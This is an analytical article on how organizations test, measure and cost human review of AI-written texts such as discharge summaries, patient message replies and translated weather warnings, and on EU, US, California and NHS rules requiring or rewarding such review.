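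When students searched for two different letters and researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. If document review works similarly, planting wrong doses would help doctors find wrong doses but not omissions. It would also make the measured detection rate higher than the rate in ordinary work without planted errors. A hospital that plants errors for a month and then stops may therefore overestimate how well its doctors will perform afterwards. If it plants errors permanently, the measured rate reflects its actual working conditions.

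### When a reviewer misses a planted error

An error planted in a discharge summary to test reviewers could reach the patient if they miss it. Airport screening tests that project an image of a gun onto the screen avoid this kind of risk because there is no real gun. If a hospital plants one error in every fiftieth draft and doctors catch 60% of them, 80 of every 10,000 summaries will still contain a planted error at sign-off.

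The risk that a planted error will get out is a good argument for using absurd ones. A squirrel in a released police report will embarrass the department but is unlikely to mislead a court. A realistic wrong dose gives a much better estimate of the detection rate, but it could make someone ill if reviewers miss it.

It would be safer to reveal a planted error when the doctor tries to sign, restore the original wording and ask for a new sign-off. If the system instead removed planted errors automatically after sign-off, it would release a text that no doctor had approved. But by the time the error is revealed, a doctor who believed a planted dose of 80 mg may have changed the next sentence to match it or told the patient, so someone also has to check the surrounding edits.

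Hospitals can avoid the risk of leaving a planted error in a live record by planting errors in copies of old drafts that they will never release. Reviewers will know that they are being tested, or may notice that the patient isn't theirs, and will probably be more careful than usual. That would make the estimated share of errors they catch somewhat too high, but for errors that could cause serious harm, an overestimate is better than taking that risk.

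### Two readers and the errors neither finds

Two people who independently read the same draft can estimate its errors without anyone planting more. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 14 different errors, so about one remains. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes this method to the mathematician George Pólya, who published it in 1975. If a draft has e errors and the readers find shares p and q of them, their lists have about pe and qe errors. If they work independently, about pqe errors are on both lists. Multiplying the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives

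(pe × qe) / pqe = e

Klazar proves that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows. For a single draft, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of shared errors. With 7 shared errors instead of 8, it rises from 15 to 17.

An organization can estimate how many errors its usual reviewer catches by having an auditor check the original draft without seeing the reviewer's changes. If the reviewer finds 12 errors and the auditor finds 10, with 8 found by both, the reviewer caught 8 of the auditor's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 80%.

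The estimated total is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The earlier pair of reviewers each catch 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. From an even mix of 100 errors, each finds 60, and on average 45 are on both lists. The estimate is then 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. The reviewers have found 75 different errors and would conclude that 5 remain, when 25 do. Errors that neither reviewer can find don't affect the estimate. All the systems in Litvak's test missed the same seven omissions, so comparing their lists would not have revealed them.

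A general formula shows how far a second reviewer falls short of squaring the miss rate. Let m be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error. If two reviewers find the same errors hard but otherwise work independently, the share that both miss is

average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

In the example, m is 10% for easy errors and 70% for hard ones. The average is 40% and the variance is 0.09, so 0.16 + 0.09 = 25% of errors get past both reviewers, rather than the 16% found by squaring the average. The more the errors differ in difficulty, the less a second reviewer with the same information helps. Experiments on searching for rare targets have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one in which adding a second searcher reduced the extra misses that come with rarity and another in which it didn't.

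False alarms instead make the two-reader estimate too high. If each reader also marks 4 correct statements as errors, with none in common, the lists grow to 16 and 14 while the overlap stays at 8, and the estimate rises from 15 to 28. Someone therefore has to check every marked error against the source before calculating the estimate.

Zhou and colleagues' two annotators found 329 errors in a subset of 33 dictated notes, but only 171 were found by both. If each annotator found 250, the estimated total is about 365, including about 36 that neither found. On the same assumption, each missed about 32% of the errors the other found. The published figure is 22%, perhaps because it is an average of rates calculated for each note. The count of serious errors is probably more complete, since most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor.

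### How far reviewers agree

Two-reader estimates also depend on the readers agreeing about what an error is. In *Real-World Summarization*, a 2025 study, pairs of annotators marked errors in the same short, AI-written hotel descriptions. Agreement was scored from 0 for no shared marks to 1 for identical ones. It was between 0.28 and 0.34 when any overlap between two marked passages counted, and between 0.11 and 0.20 when the annotators also had to choose the same type of error.

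Carelessness probably caused much of this disagreement, since most of these annotators failed the attention checks. Trained people do better but still disagree. The eight coders in Guo and colleagues' study reached only moderate agreement on how to classify each edit, even after several practice rounds.

Lawyers have studied the problem for much longer. In a lawsuit or investigation, they may have to decide which of many thousands of documents are relevant and must go to the other side. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects results on how often reviewers choose the same documents. It measures overlap, the number of documents both reviewers chose divided by the number at least one chose. In the best-known study, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) had two teams repeat an earlier review. *FOMO* (2021) reports that the teams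 found 49% and 54% of the relevant documents, but agreed on only 28% of those either team chose.

| Reviewers compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Each 2010 team and the original reviewers | 0.16 |
| The two 2010 teams | 0.28 |
| Retired analysts | 0.30 to 0.35 |
| An expert and contract lawyers, 2026 case | 0.32 |
| One archivist, judging the same documents twice | 0.60 to 0.81 |

The 2026 case used documents from the opioid industry. Contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the lawyers had accepted. Cormack and Grossman caution that such disagreement doesn't make either side unreasonable, because relevance is a matter of judgment. *FOMO* adds that two teams can pick different documents and still find the same information.

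An omission in a summary is harder to make up for, because there may be no other document that contains the missing fact. Deciding whether a fact is important enough to include takes similar judgment to deciding whether a document is relevant, so auditors will probably disagree more about omissions than about wrong doses. A hospital can reduce the disagreement by having two clinicians agree on the essential facts in each chart before anyone sees the draft. It should also report omissions separately, because a change of auditor could by itself raise or lower an overall error rate.

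### How many released texts to audit

An auditor who finds no errors in a sample can apply the rule of three, as with the serious errors in the pediatric trial. The rule comes from a short calculation. If a share x of released texts is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen texts are all correct is (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

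If an auditor finds no errors in 300 texts, the upper limit on the share of faulty texts is about 1%. The figures below show how many texts an auditor must check to show that the share is below a given limit, depending on whether they find no faulty texts or one.

| Upper limit on the share of faulty texts | Texts needed if none is faulty | Texts needed if one is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
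| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

An auditor who planned a sample on the assumption that it would contain no faulty texts, and then finds one, has to enlarge the sample or accept a higher limit on the error rate. Enlarging the sample only after seeing the error makes the stated confidence somewhat too high, so it is better to choose the sample size and the number of permitted errors in advance.

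The texts also have to be a random sample of independent cases. In *Counting the Bandages*, 140 AI-written financial briefs contained no errors, which gives an upper limit of 2.1% on the error rate. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, and a model that reads a filing correctly once will probably read it correctly again. Similarly, 300 summaries by one careful doctor are weak evidence about summaries by other doctors in the hospital.

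The limit also rises when auditors miss faulty texts. If they recognize only 70% of them, finding none in 300 means the true rate could be as high as 1.4%, not 1%. A new version of the software may make different mistakes, so the hospital can't simply add last year's clean audits to this year's.

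## What review costs and when it is worth it

Checking a draft takes a reviewer's time and keeps the recipient waiting, and reviewers sometimes add mistakes of their own. To judge whether review is worth it, a hospital therefore needs to know how many errors its doctors catch, how much harm those errors would have done, how long the review takes, and how many mistakes it introduces.

Researchers have mostly studied the first cost, time, and mostly with the draft replies that appear in a clinician's inbox under a patient's message.

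### How long draft replies take

In one of the first large tests, 162 clinicians at Stanford received GPT-4 drafts of replies to messages for five weeks in the summer of 2023. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used 20% of the drafts on average and spent as much time reading and answering messages as before, but their scores for workload and exhaustion improved.

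Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, ran a better-controlled test in San Diego. They randomly assigned 25 doctors to get access to drafts immediately and 27 to get it three weeks later, and also followed 70 colleagues who had no drafts. Over 10,679 replies, doctors with access took 21.8% longer to read messages. They wrote their replies 5.9% faster, though that difference could be chance, and the replies were 17.9% longer. Before the drafts arrived, these doctors typically took about 26 seconds to read a message and 70 to answer it, so the changes amount to roughly six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing per message.

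A New York study seems to contradict both results. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals over ten months and reports that responses were 6.76% faster with drafts. The median time was 331 seconds for replies that began from a draft and 355 for those written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

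Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. The San Diego figures include every reply by a doctor who had access to drafts, even when the doctor ignored the draft. The New York figure compares replies that used a draft with replies that didn't. Clinicians presumably use the good drafts and write the difficult replies themselves, so some of the 24-second difference would exist even if the drafts saved no time.

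The New York professionals also started from the draft in only 19.4% of their replies. Even if each of those replies saved the full 24 seconds, the average reply would be less than five seconds faster, a difference the Stanford pilot was too small to detect.

Unused drafts take time too, and the New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Of every 100 messages, about 20 get a reply and about 4 of those replies start from the draft, which saves roughly 93 seconds in total. If clinicians spend an average of one second glancing at each of the 96 unused drafts, that cancels the saving.

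Clinicians may well spend more time reading when they are given AI drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a patient's message and a draft reply takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. In San Diego, reading time rose by much less, perhaps because doctors read only some of the drafts properly. The obvious remedy, which the New York researchers recommend, is to generate drafts only for the kinds of message where clinicians tend to use them.

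| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 162 clinicians before and after they got drafts | No change in time |
| San Diego, 2023 | Doctors with and without access to drafts | Reading 21.8% slower, no significant change in writing |
| New York, 2023–2024 | Replies started from a draft and replies written from scratch | 331 seconds instead of 355 |
| Dartmouth, 2026 | AI drafts and clinicians' own replies to the same messages | 25% to 26% less editing expected, no time measured |

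The three studies that measured time all tested tools from 2023 and 2024. Better models should produce more usable drafts, but a clinician still has to read each one and check it against the chart. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes the measured time savings as inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

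### Did Dartmouth measure time?

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, and warns that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. The researchers didn't measure time, though they plan to. They inferred the amount of editing by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written without them.

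*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates the editing needed to turn an AI draft into the clinician's own reply. A language model checks each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. The researchers then calculate how much of the draft the clinician would have to delete and how much of the reply would still need writing. With the best commercial setup, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 20% of the draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered about 43% of what the clinician wrote. The researchers combine these two shares into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

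The 26% comes from a set of 100 partly artificial messages, so the result is less firm than the large number of conversations makes it look. About 144,000 of those conversations were used to train the models.

The score also counts deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one. A doctor can delete a paragraph in a second or two, so a long draft with one useful sentence could save time and still score badly. The method assumes that doctors will turn every draft into exactly the reply they would have written, but doctors often accept a different reply that is good enough, or one they haven't read closely.

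Seegmiller and colleagues tested their measure by treating one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, which scored 0.24. By this measure, a competent colleague's reply would save slightly less editing than the best AI draft, so much of the editing reflects differences between clinicians rather than faults in the drafts.

The comparison shows more about what drafts leave out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models with minimal instructions did so in 2% of drafts. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft discussed her diet, while the doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. Checking each sentence for accuracy wouldn't reveal that this question was missing.

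Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, guesses that drafts will help substantially once doctors edit less than 30% of the content. Doctors who work with him say that drafts save them about a quarter of the time they spend on short messages. Both figures are plausible, but neither has been measured yet.

### Discharge summaries: reported and measured savings

Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, describe a nine-week pilot in a Dutch academic hospital. The software drafted 379 discharge summaries for 21 residents and 4 physician assistants. Of the users who responded, 86.9% said they spent less time on documentation, 60.9% reported less administrative work and 91.3% wanted to keep using the tool. These percentages are consistent with 23 respondents, 20 of whom reported saving time.

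These are reported savings. The researchers give no measured figure and write that accurately measuring the time users spend on discharge summaries "remains challenging".

The system's records show that people copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could identify AI-written content in only 29.1% of the final letters. Doctors may have rewritten much of what they copied, or copied it for reference and then deleted it. Either would take time, and would be surprising if most drafts needed only a quick check and a signature.

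The users could still be right, but a hospital shouldn't calculate staffing from how they feel about the tool. At Stanford, clinicians also felt less burdened while their measured time stayed the same. Feeling less exhausted is a benefit a hospital can reasonably pay for, as long as it doesn't also count it as saved hours.

The time AI saves on documentation varies between studies. *Validating Digital Scribes* cites a study of 21 clinicians who took a median of 186 seconds to summarize with an AI tool and 202 seconds without it. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports a bigger difference in a small orthopedics test, where doctors took 55 seconds to edit an AI note and 81 seconds to write one themselves. That would save about 17 minutes a day in a clinic with 40 new patients a day.

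Speeding up review can increase the time spent per error caught. If reviewers halve the time they spend on each draft but their detection rate falls from 60% to 20%, each error they catch takes 50% more reviewing time than before. This would look like an improvement in a study that measured only time per draft.

### Late weather warnings and wrong ones

A review delay matters more for a tornado warning, where a few minutes can decide whether people reach shelter, than for a discharge summary, where a family may wait an hour for a signature.

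The US National Weather Service translates some of its forecasts and warnings with software from the AI company LILT. Bilingual forecasters used to do this by hand, on top of their normal work. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, took between 45 minutes and an hour to translate a hurricane advisory into Spanish. With the software, they needed 10 to 15 minutes in 2022 and 5 to 7 in 2023.

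In that pilot, forecasters had an hour to review and edit each translation before the system released it automatically. This limits the delay, which is sensible for a hurricane that is still days away. But a translation can go out unread if the forecaster is busy, and forecasters are busiest during storms.

Other translations go out without a pause for human review, so people check them only after release, if at all. Slides by the National Weather Service (2024) describe an automated process that sends an office's English text to LILT once it is issued and posts the translation online, with no human check among the steps. Translation takes about a minute, according to MeriTalk. The public website shows the English text on the same page and lets readers rate each translation with a thumbs up or down, according to the National Weather Service's *Experimental NWS Translation Website* (2025).

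In April 2025, the translations stopped altogether after the contract with LILT lapsed (Kemp, 2025, *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages*). Grist found that the National Weather Service had also stopped radio translations in its southern region, where 77 million people live, and didn't plan to return to the previous method. The government reinstated the contract on April 24, and service was due back by April 28 (Eos, 2025, *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice*).

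The pause, which was unrelated to quality, shows that the realistic alternative to the software was no translation. When the software stopped, the agency chose not to bring back its earlier method in the southern region, so radio broadcasts there went out without Spanish translations. Officials from two regional offices had told auditors that only AI could deliver translations effectively in real time, according to Smart Cities Dive. Requiring a bilingual forecaster to approve every translation would similarly prevent translations in any office without a bilingual forecaster.

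The service has grown since then. In December 2025, the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of forecast offices were taking part, with translations into five languages, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. By June 2026, more than 30 offices were using the software, according to *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (Yoksoulian, 2026). The translations remain separate from emergency phone alerts, which the Weather Service sends only in English and Spanish. About 26 million people in the US have limited English.

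Wrong translations can also be deadly. In 1987, a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas, where many people spoke only Spanish. A Spanish-language radio station had broadcast the warning, but Yoksoulian reports that the literal translation failed because the English word "warning" has no Spanish equivalent. People evidently did not understand how urgent the warning was, though nobody knows how many a better translation would have saved.

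A simple comparison is possible if a seriously wrong warning is as bad as none. Let s be the share of people who lose their chance to take shelter because of the delay. As long as serious errors are uncommon, review helps roughly when

p·d > s

where p is the share of translations with a serious error and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Take a p of 2% and a d of 60%, which gives 1.2%. If a tornado is ten minutes away and a five-minute review leaves 15% of people without time to reach shelter, review does far more harm than good. If a hurricane is two days away and the same five minutes affect one person in a thousand, review is clearly worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but for a tornado they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten to change the answer.

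Nobody seems to have published a real value for p. Yoksoulian quotes "accuracy scores above 95%", and the score in the San Juan pilot measured how well the software predicted the words that forecasters used. If one word in twenty is different, the change could be a harmless synonym, or it could result in people being told to leave a building instead of staying inside. GAO found that the Weather Service had no measurable performance goals for the project and recommended that it set some. The number of misleading translations would be a good first measure.

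Agencies can avoid much of the conflict between speed and accuracy by reviewing the wording of alerts before an emergency. From 2028, the US telecommunications regulator will require mobile carriers to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages. Translators can spend weeks on a template without delaying the alert. But templates can't include every local detail, and evacuation orders often depend on those details.

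### When review pays

The same reasoning works in money. Let L be the average loss from releasing a text with an error, c the cost of a review and w the cost of the delay it causes. Without review, the expected loss per text is p·L. With review, the organization pays c + w and still loses p(1 − d)·L from the errors that get past the reviewer. If the reviewer adds an error to a share f of texts, it loses another f·L. Review is worth its cost when

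p·d·L > c + w + f·L

For example, an office that reviews 1,000 drafts at $6 each, the price of about two and a half minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour, spends $6,000. If 4% of the drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, they catch 24, at $250 per error. If the software improves so that only 0.4% of drafts contain an error, reviewers catch an average of 2.4 errors for the same $6,000, or $2,500 per error.

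Nobody can put an exact price on harm to a patient or on a wrongly refused asylum claim. But an organization can turn the rule around and calculate the smallest loss at which review pays:

L = (c + w) / (p·d − f)

The organization then only has to judge whether a typical error does more harm than it costs to catch. At a p·d of 2.4%, catching one error costs $250, which most hospitals would pay to stop a wrong dose but few newsrooms would pay to stop a clumsy headline.

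The formula also shows how much reviewers' own mistakes matter once drafts are good. The figures below assume $6 per review and no cost of delay.

| Faulty drafts | Detection rate | Cost per error avoided if reviewers add none | Cost per error avoided if they add one per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% | $250 | $261 |
| 0.4% | 60% | $2,500 | $4,286 |
| 0.4% | 30% | $5,000 | $30,000 |

In the last row, reviewers remove 1.2 errors per 1,000 texts and add 1. If they added more than 1.2, review would do harm even if it were free. This assumes that the errors they add are as serious as the ones they remove, which is probably too pessimistic if their edits mostly change style.

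Reviewers' mistakes accumulate. LILT's linguists checked about 44,000 sentences from San Juan's past translations and removed more than 9,000 inconsistent phrasings, outdated terms and similar problems. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues attribute many of them to minor human errors or to changes in the office's preferences. Experts can also approve a correct word that some readers may not know. San Juan's forecasters had always translated "thunderstorm" as *tronada*, which Cubans and Mexicans on the agency's staff didn't recognize. The national version now uses *tormenta* or *tormenta eléctrica*.

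An average value for L can be misleading, because reviewers may be good at catching minor errors and bad at catching serious ones. For example, 1,000 summaries might contain 100 clumsy phrases that each do $5 of harm and 5 wrong doses that each do $20,000. If reviewers catch 90 of the phrases and, on average, 2.5 of the doses, their detection rate is 88%. They prevent $450 of harm by catching the phrases and $50,000 by catching the doses. If they caught none of the doses, their detection rate would fall only to 86%, but the harm they prevent would fall by 99%. The calculation therefore has to treat each kind of error separately and add up the results.

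These refinements hardly matter where serious errors are common. Hu and colleagues cite a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. If each review costs $6 and reviewers catch 60% of these drafts, stopping one costs $143. Better models have probably lowered the 7%, but even at 0.7% the cost would be about $1,400, which is cheap if a good share of those replies would have hurt someone.

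The rule compares reviewing a draft with releasing it unread. Deciding whether to use a draft at all requires a different calculation, because an organization can also have someone write the text from scratch, which takes longer and introduces its own errors.

### Reviewing only some of the texts

When reviewing everything costs too much, an organization can review a random sample or only the texts that software flags as doubtful. Portugal tried flagging on a large scale in a program that reimburses people for making their homes more energy-efficient. The program received about 80,000 applications with around 11 documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for each application.

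Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, built a system in which GPT-4o reads the documents and compares them with what the applicant entered. If the invoice total matches the claim, the system labels the item "No Verification Needed". Otherwise, it flags the item for a reviewer to check by hand. It also flagged about 10% of the documents for manual checking because it couldn't handle their formats. Processing an application cost about nine cents.

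In a test on 200 applications with about 7,000 fields, roughly 76% of the checks were counted as needing no human. This figure overstates the share that could safely go unreviewed, because it includes results with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit, that a reviewer would have to see to catch.

Reviewers handled about 20% more applications with the system, much less than one might expect from the 76%. Either these checks made up only about a quarter of the work, or reviewers kept doing some that the system had marked for skipping. Both are likely. Some reviewers lost confidence in the system after a few errors or false alarms, even though most of these were minor.

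Marques and colleagues also report that the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, and take this as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. That may be so, but appeals don't reveal overpayments, because nobody appeals when the system overlooks an inflated invoice and they get too much money. The test set contained very few such misses, which is better evidence than the drop in appeals. Still, the team prioritized avoiding false alarms, because these create extra work for reviewers and overlooked errors do not.

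The same team's use of GPT-4o to summarize business funding applications of more than 50 pages is more worrying. Before reviewers had the tool, their summaries scored 0.77 for similarity to the AI's, on a scale where 1 is identical. Once they worked from the AI's drafts, the score was 0.99. Marques and colleagues see this as a gain in consistency, but it could equally mean that reviewers now approve the drafts almost unchanged. The second group had only 11 applications, so the evidence is limited. Comparing invoice totals has a right answer, but a summary can match the AI's draft word for word and still omit the applicant's biggest risk.

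Suppose that software checks the same 1,000 drafts with 40 errors and flags 80% of the faulty drafts and 10% of the good ones. Reviewers again catch 60% of the errors in the drafts they see, at $6 per review. The software's cost is small enough to ignore.

| What people review | Drafts reviewed | Cost | Errors caught | Cost per error caught | Faulty texts released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | $6,000 | 24 | $250 | 16 |
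| A random tenth | 100 | $600 | 2.4 | $250 | 37.6 |
| Flagged drafts | 128 | $768 | 19.2 | $40 | 20.8 |
| Flagged drafts and a random tenth of the rest | 215 | $1,291 | 19.7 | $66 | 20.3 |

Reviewing a random sample costs less in total than reviewing everything, but it costs the same per error caught. If catching an error is worth $250, the office should review everything, and if it isn't, reviewing a random tenth isn't worth the money either. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how many texts contain errors.

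Reviewing only flagged drafts catches four-fifths as many errors as reviewing every draft, for about an eighth of the cost. One in four of the drafts that reviewers read would also contain an error, instead of one in 25, and people generally search better when errors are more common.

Whether to review the unflagged drafts as well depends on how much catching the extra errors is worth. Reviewing all 872 would cost $5,232 and catch 4.8 more errors, or about $1,090 per error. A hospital might pay that for discharge summaries, but a company that summarizes its own meetings probably wouldn't. The average cost of $250 per error doesn't show this difference, because it combines doubtful drafts, where errors cost less to catch, with drafts that are nearly always fine, where they cost much more.

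Reviewing only what the software flags looks worse if the flags miss the most harmful errors. If 10 of the 40 errors are omissions and the software flags only one of those, the other nine reach their recipients unreviewed. A full review would stop about three of the ten, even if reviewers caught only 30% of omissions. Errors in the source also get through. In the Portuguese program, a forged invoice that matched the claim would have passed as needing no verification.

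San Juan's forecasters reviewed selectively in another way. Once a person had approved a translated sentence, the software stored it and reused it whenever the same English sentence came up, so forecasters could concentrate on new sentences. Weather bulletins are repetitive, which helps explain why translation became so much faster. But a forecaster's mistake could also return as a verified translation in every later bulletin that used the sentence, until someone checked the stored translations.

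An organization can also choose which texts to review by how much harm an error could do, rather than by where errors are likely. A hospital could have a pharmacist check every summary that changes a drug dose, even if the software flags none of them. This makes sense when L varies more between texts than p does and is easier to judge in advance. It would have covered the heart patient's furosemide, but possibly not the missing warning about ibuprofen, because leaving a drug out of a summary doesn't trigger a pharmacist's review. To catch such omissions, the selection rule would have to use the chart as well as the draft.

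An organization that reviews only selected texts also needs to check a random sample of the rest to find out what it is missing. In the example, only 8 of the 872 unflagged drafts are faulty, so a random tenth would usually contain one faulty draft or none. The office would need to combine results from many batches to tell whether its flags were still working.

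## Rules on review of public information and patient communication

A US rule on medical translation and the NHS guidance for England require a person to review the machine-written text they cover. The EU's rule on public information and California's rule on messages to patients let an organization release such text unreviewed with a label that discloses the use of AI, or have someone review it and leave the label off.

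| Rule | Text it covers | Who reviews | What counts as review | If nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Published text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Someone with relevant knowledge, or a responsible editor | Examining the substance, with fact-checking as the minimum | The publisher must label the text |
| California, AB 3030 | Messages to patients about their health | Any licensed or certified health care provider | "Read and reviewed", with no definition | The message needs a disclaimer and directions for reaching a person |
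| US, 45 CFR 92.201 | Machine translations of critical, technical or similarly demanding health texts | A qualified human translator | No definition | The provider breaks the rule, even with a label |
| England, NHS guidance | Notes and letters from software that records consultations | The clinician who used the software | Checking every note and correcting it before it enters the record | The clinician has ignored the guidance and still answers for the errors |

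### Public information in the EU

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required organizations to disclose when they use AI to write or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if someone also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

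The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 20, 2026) explain these terms. They are meant to guide the national authorities that enforce the law, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it. The heart patient's discharge summary doesn't qualify, nor does a company's internal memo or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user. "Public interest" covers politics, public services, the courts, health, consumer safety and much else that people might debate. The guidelines' examples include an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of a journalist's article about a town council decision, and a weather institute's AI-written post warning of a storm.

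Review requires someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment to examine the substance of the text deliberately and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that power in practice. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, repeats that spell-checking and other formal checks don't count. The guidelines also rule out review by a second AI system, the mere existence of an editorial policy, and approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content.

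Suppose a council votes to close a swimming pool for the winter, and the AI summary of a newspaper's article reports that the pool is closing for good. The newspaper has to label the summary if an editor only fixes a comma before publishing it, but not if the editor compares it with the article. An editor who makes that comparison will probably notice the mistake, but the newspaper can leave the label off even if the editor checks the facts conscientiously and misses it.

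The length of a check doesn't by itself show whether it was done properly. At *Bergens Tidende*, a reporter can check a short version of an article in a few seconds. That may be enough for someone who finished writing the article ten minutes ago and has three sentences to compare with it, but not for a colleague who hasn't read the article.

Fact-checking also does little to catch omissions. If the summary leaves out that the pool will reopen in April, every sentence in it can still be true. An examination of "the substance" could reasonably include checking for omissions, but the definition doesn't mention them.

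The guidelines' example of a reviewed public safety warning is one that a public official approves before the civil protection agency sends it out on its own responsibility. The official presumably has to check the facts, since cursory approval doesn't count. Because the rules reward review instead of requiring it, an agency that has no time for this can send the warning immediately with a label, which is a real advantage for tornado warnings and other alerts where minutes count.

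Under a further exception, police can publish AI-generated text without a review or a label if the law authorizes them to use AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The European Commission gives the example of an AI-generated warning on social media about a terrorist threat.

### Changes and records under the EU rule

The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change to the text after sign-off. For example, if an editor approves an article and software then condenses it for a phone app, someone has to review the condensed version or the publisher has to label it. The guidelines also accept an AI-assisted translation of a human-written article without a label if a person has reviewed the translation.

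This covers one way errors enter after review, but only if AI makes the change. If a colleague retypes "until April" as "until August" after sign-off, the error is as serious as any the software might make, yet the exception still applies. A publisher that locks approved texts and requires a new sign-off for every change would catch both human and AI errors, and wouldn't have to decide which AI changes are substantive.

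Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. A person, an editorial board or a company can hold it, and the public should be able to find their contact details easily so that readers who notice an error can report it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) lets news media that already follow editorial standards under media law rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must record the name, role and contact details of the person or organization with editorial responsibility, and keep an overview of the measures and staff they devote to review. They may document the review of individual texts but don't have to.

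An authority can use such an overview to estimate how much time reviewers had for each article. If a company publishes 400 AI-written articles a day and employs two reviewers who each work eight hours, they have an average of 2.4 minutes per article, which is hardly enough to check the facts of a long one. But the overview doesn't show whether anyone read a particular article. If that article turns out to be false, the company can show what the reviewer did if it kept the draft and the reviewer's corrections. The required records alone show only that it had a policy, which the guidelines don't accept as review.

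Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, also notes that signatories are expressly not required to record individual reviews. This makes practical sense because a small publisher could spend more time logging the check of a three-sentence summary than checking it. A system that automatically saves the first draft and the published text would avoid most of this work.

The code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act, according to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signatories get an officially accepted way to show that they comply, while others have to find their own way and may face more requests for information. According to the European Commission (2026), 219 organizations had signed the section on labeling by November 18, including Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian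 news sites.

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. An organization that leaves off a required label can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, with some allowance for smaller companies. Article 50(4) has no penalty for publishing an error, so an organization can comply fully by labeling everything it publishes without reviewing any of it.

### Messages to patients in California

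AB 3030, a California law in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt. According to the text published by FindLaw, a letter or email must begin with a disclaimer that AI generated it. An online chat must display the disclaimer throughout, and a recorded or AI-voiced call must give it at the start and end. Each message must also explain how the patient can reach a human.

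None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law does not define "read and reviewed", though it does define "clinic", "physician's office" and "artificial intelligence".

A doctor who reads the draft reply recommending ibuprofen to the man with heart failure, finds it polite and medically ordinary, and clicks "send" has certainly read it. A court might decide that "reviewed" requires something more, because otherwise the legislature wouldn't have needed the second word. But the law's text doesn't require the doctor to open the chart, where the pharmacist's warning is. Under the EU's definition, the doctor would have had to check the facts, most importantly whether this patient can safely take ibuprofen. That stricter definition applies to council news but not to private messages, so medical advice sent to a patient is subject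 to the looser one.

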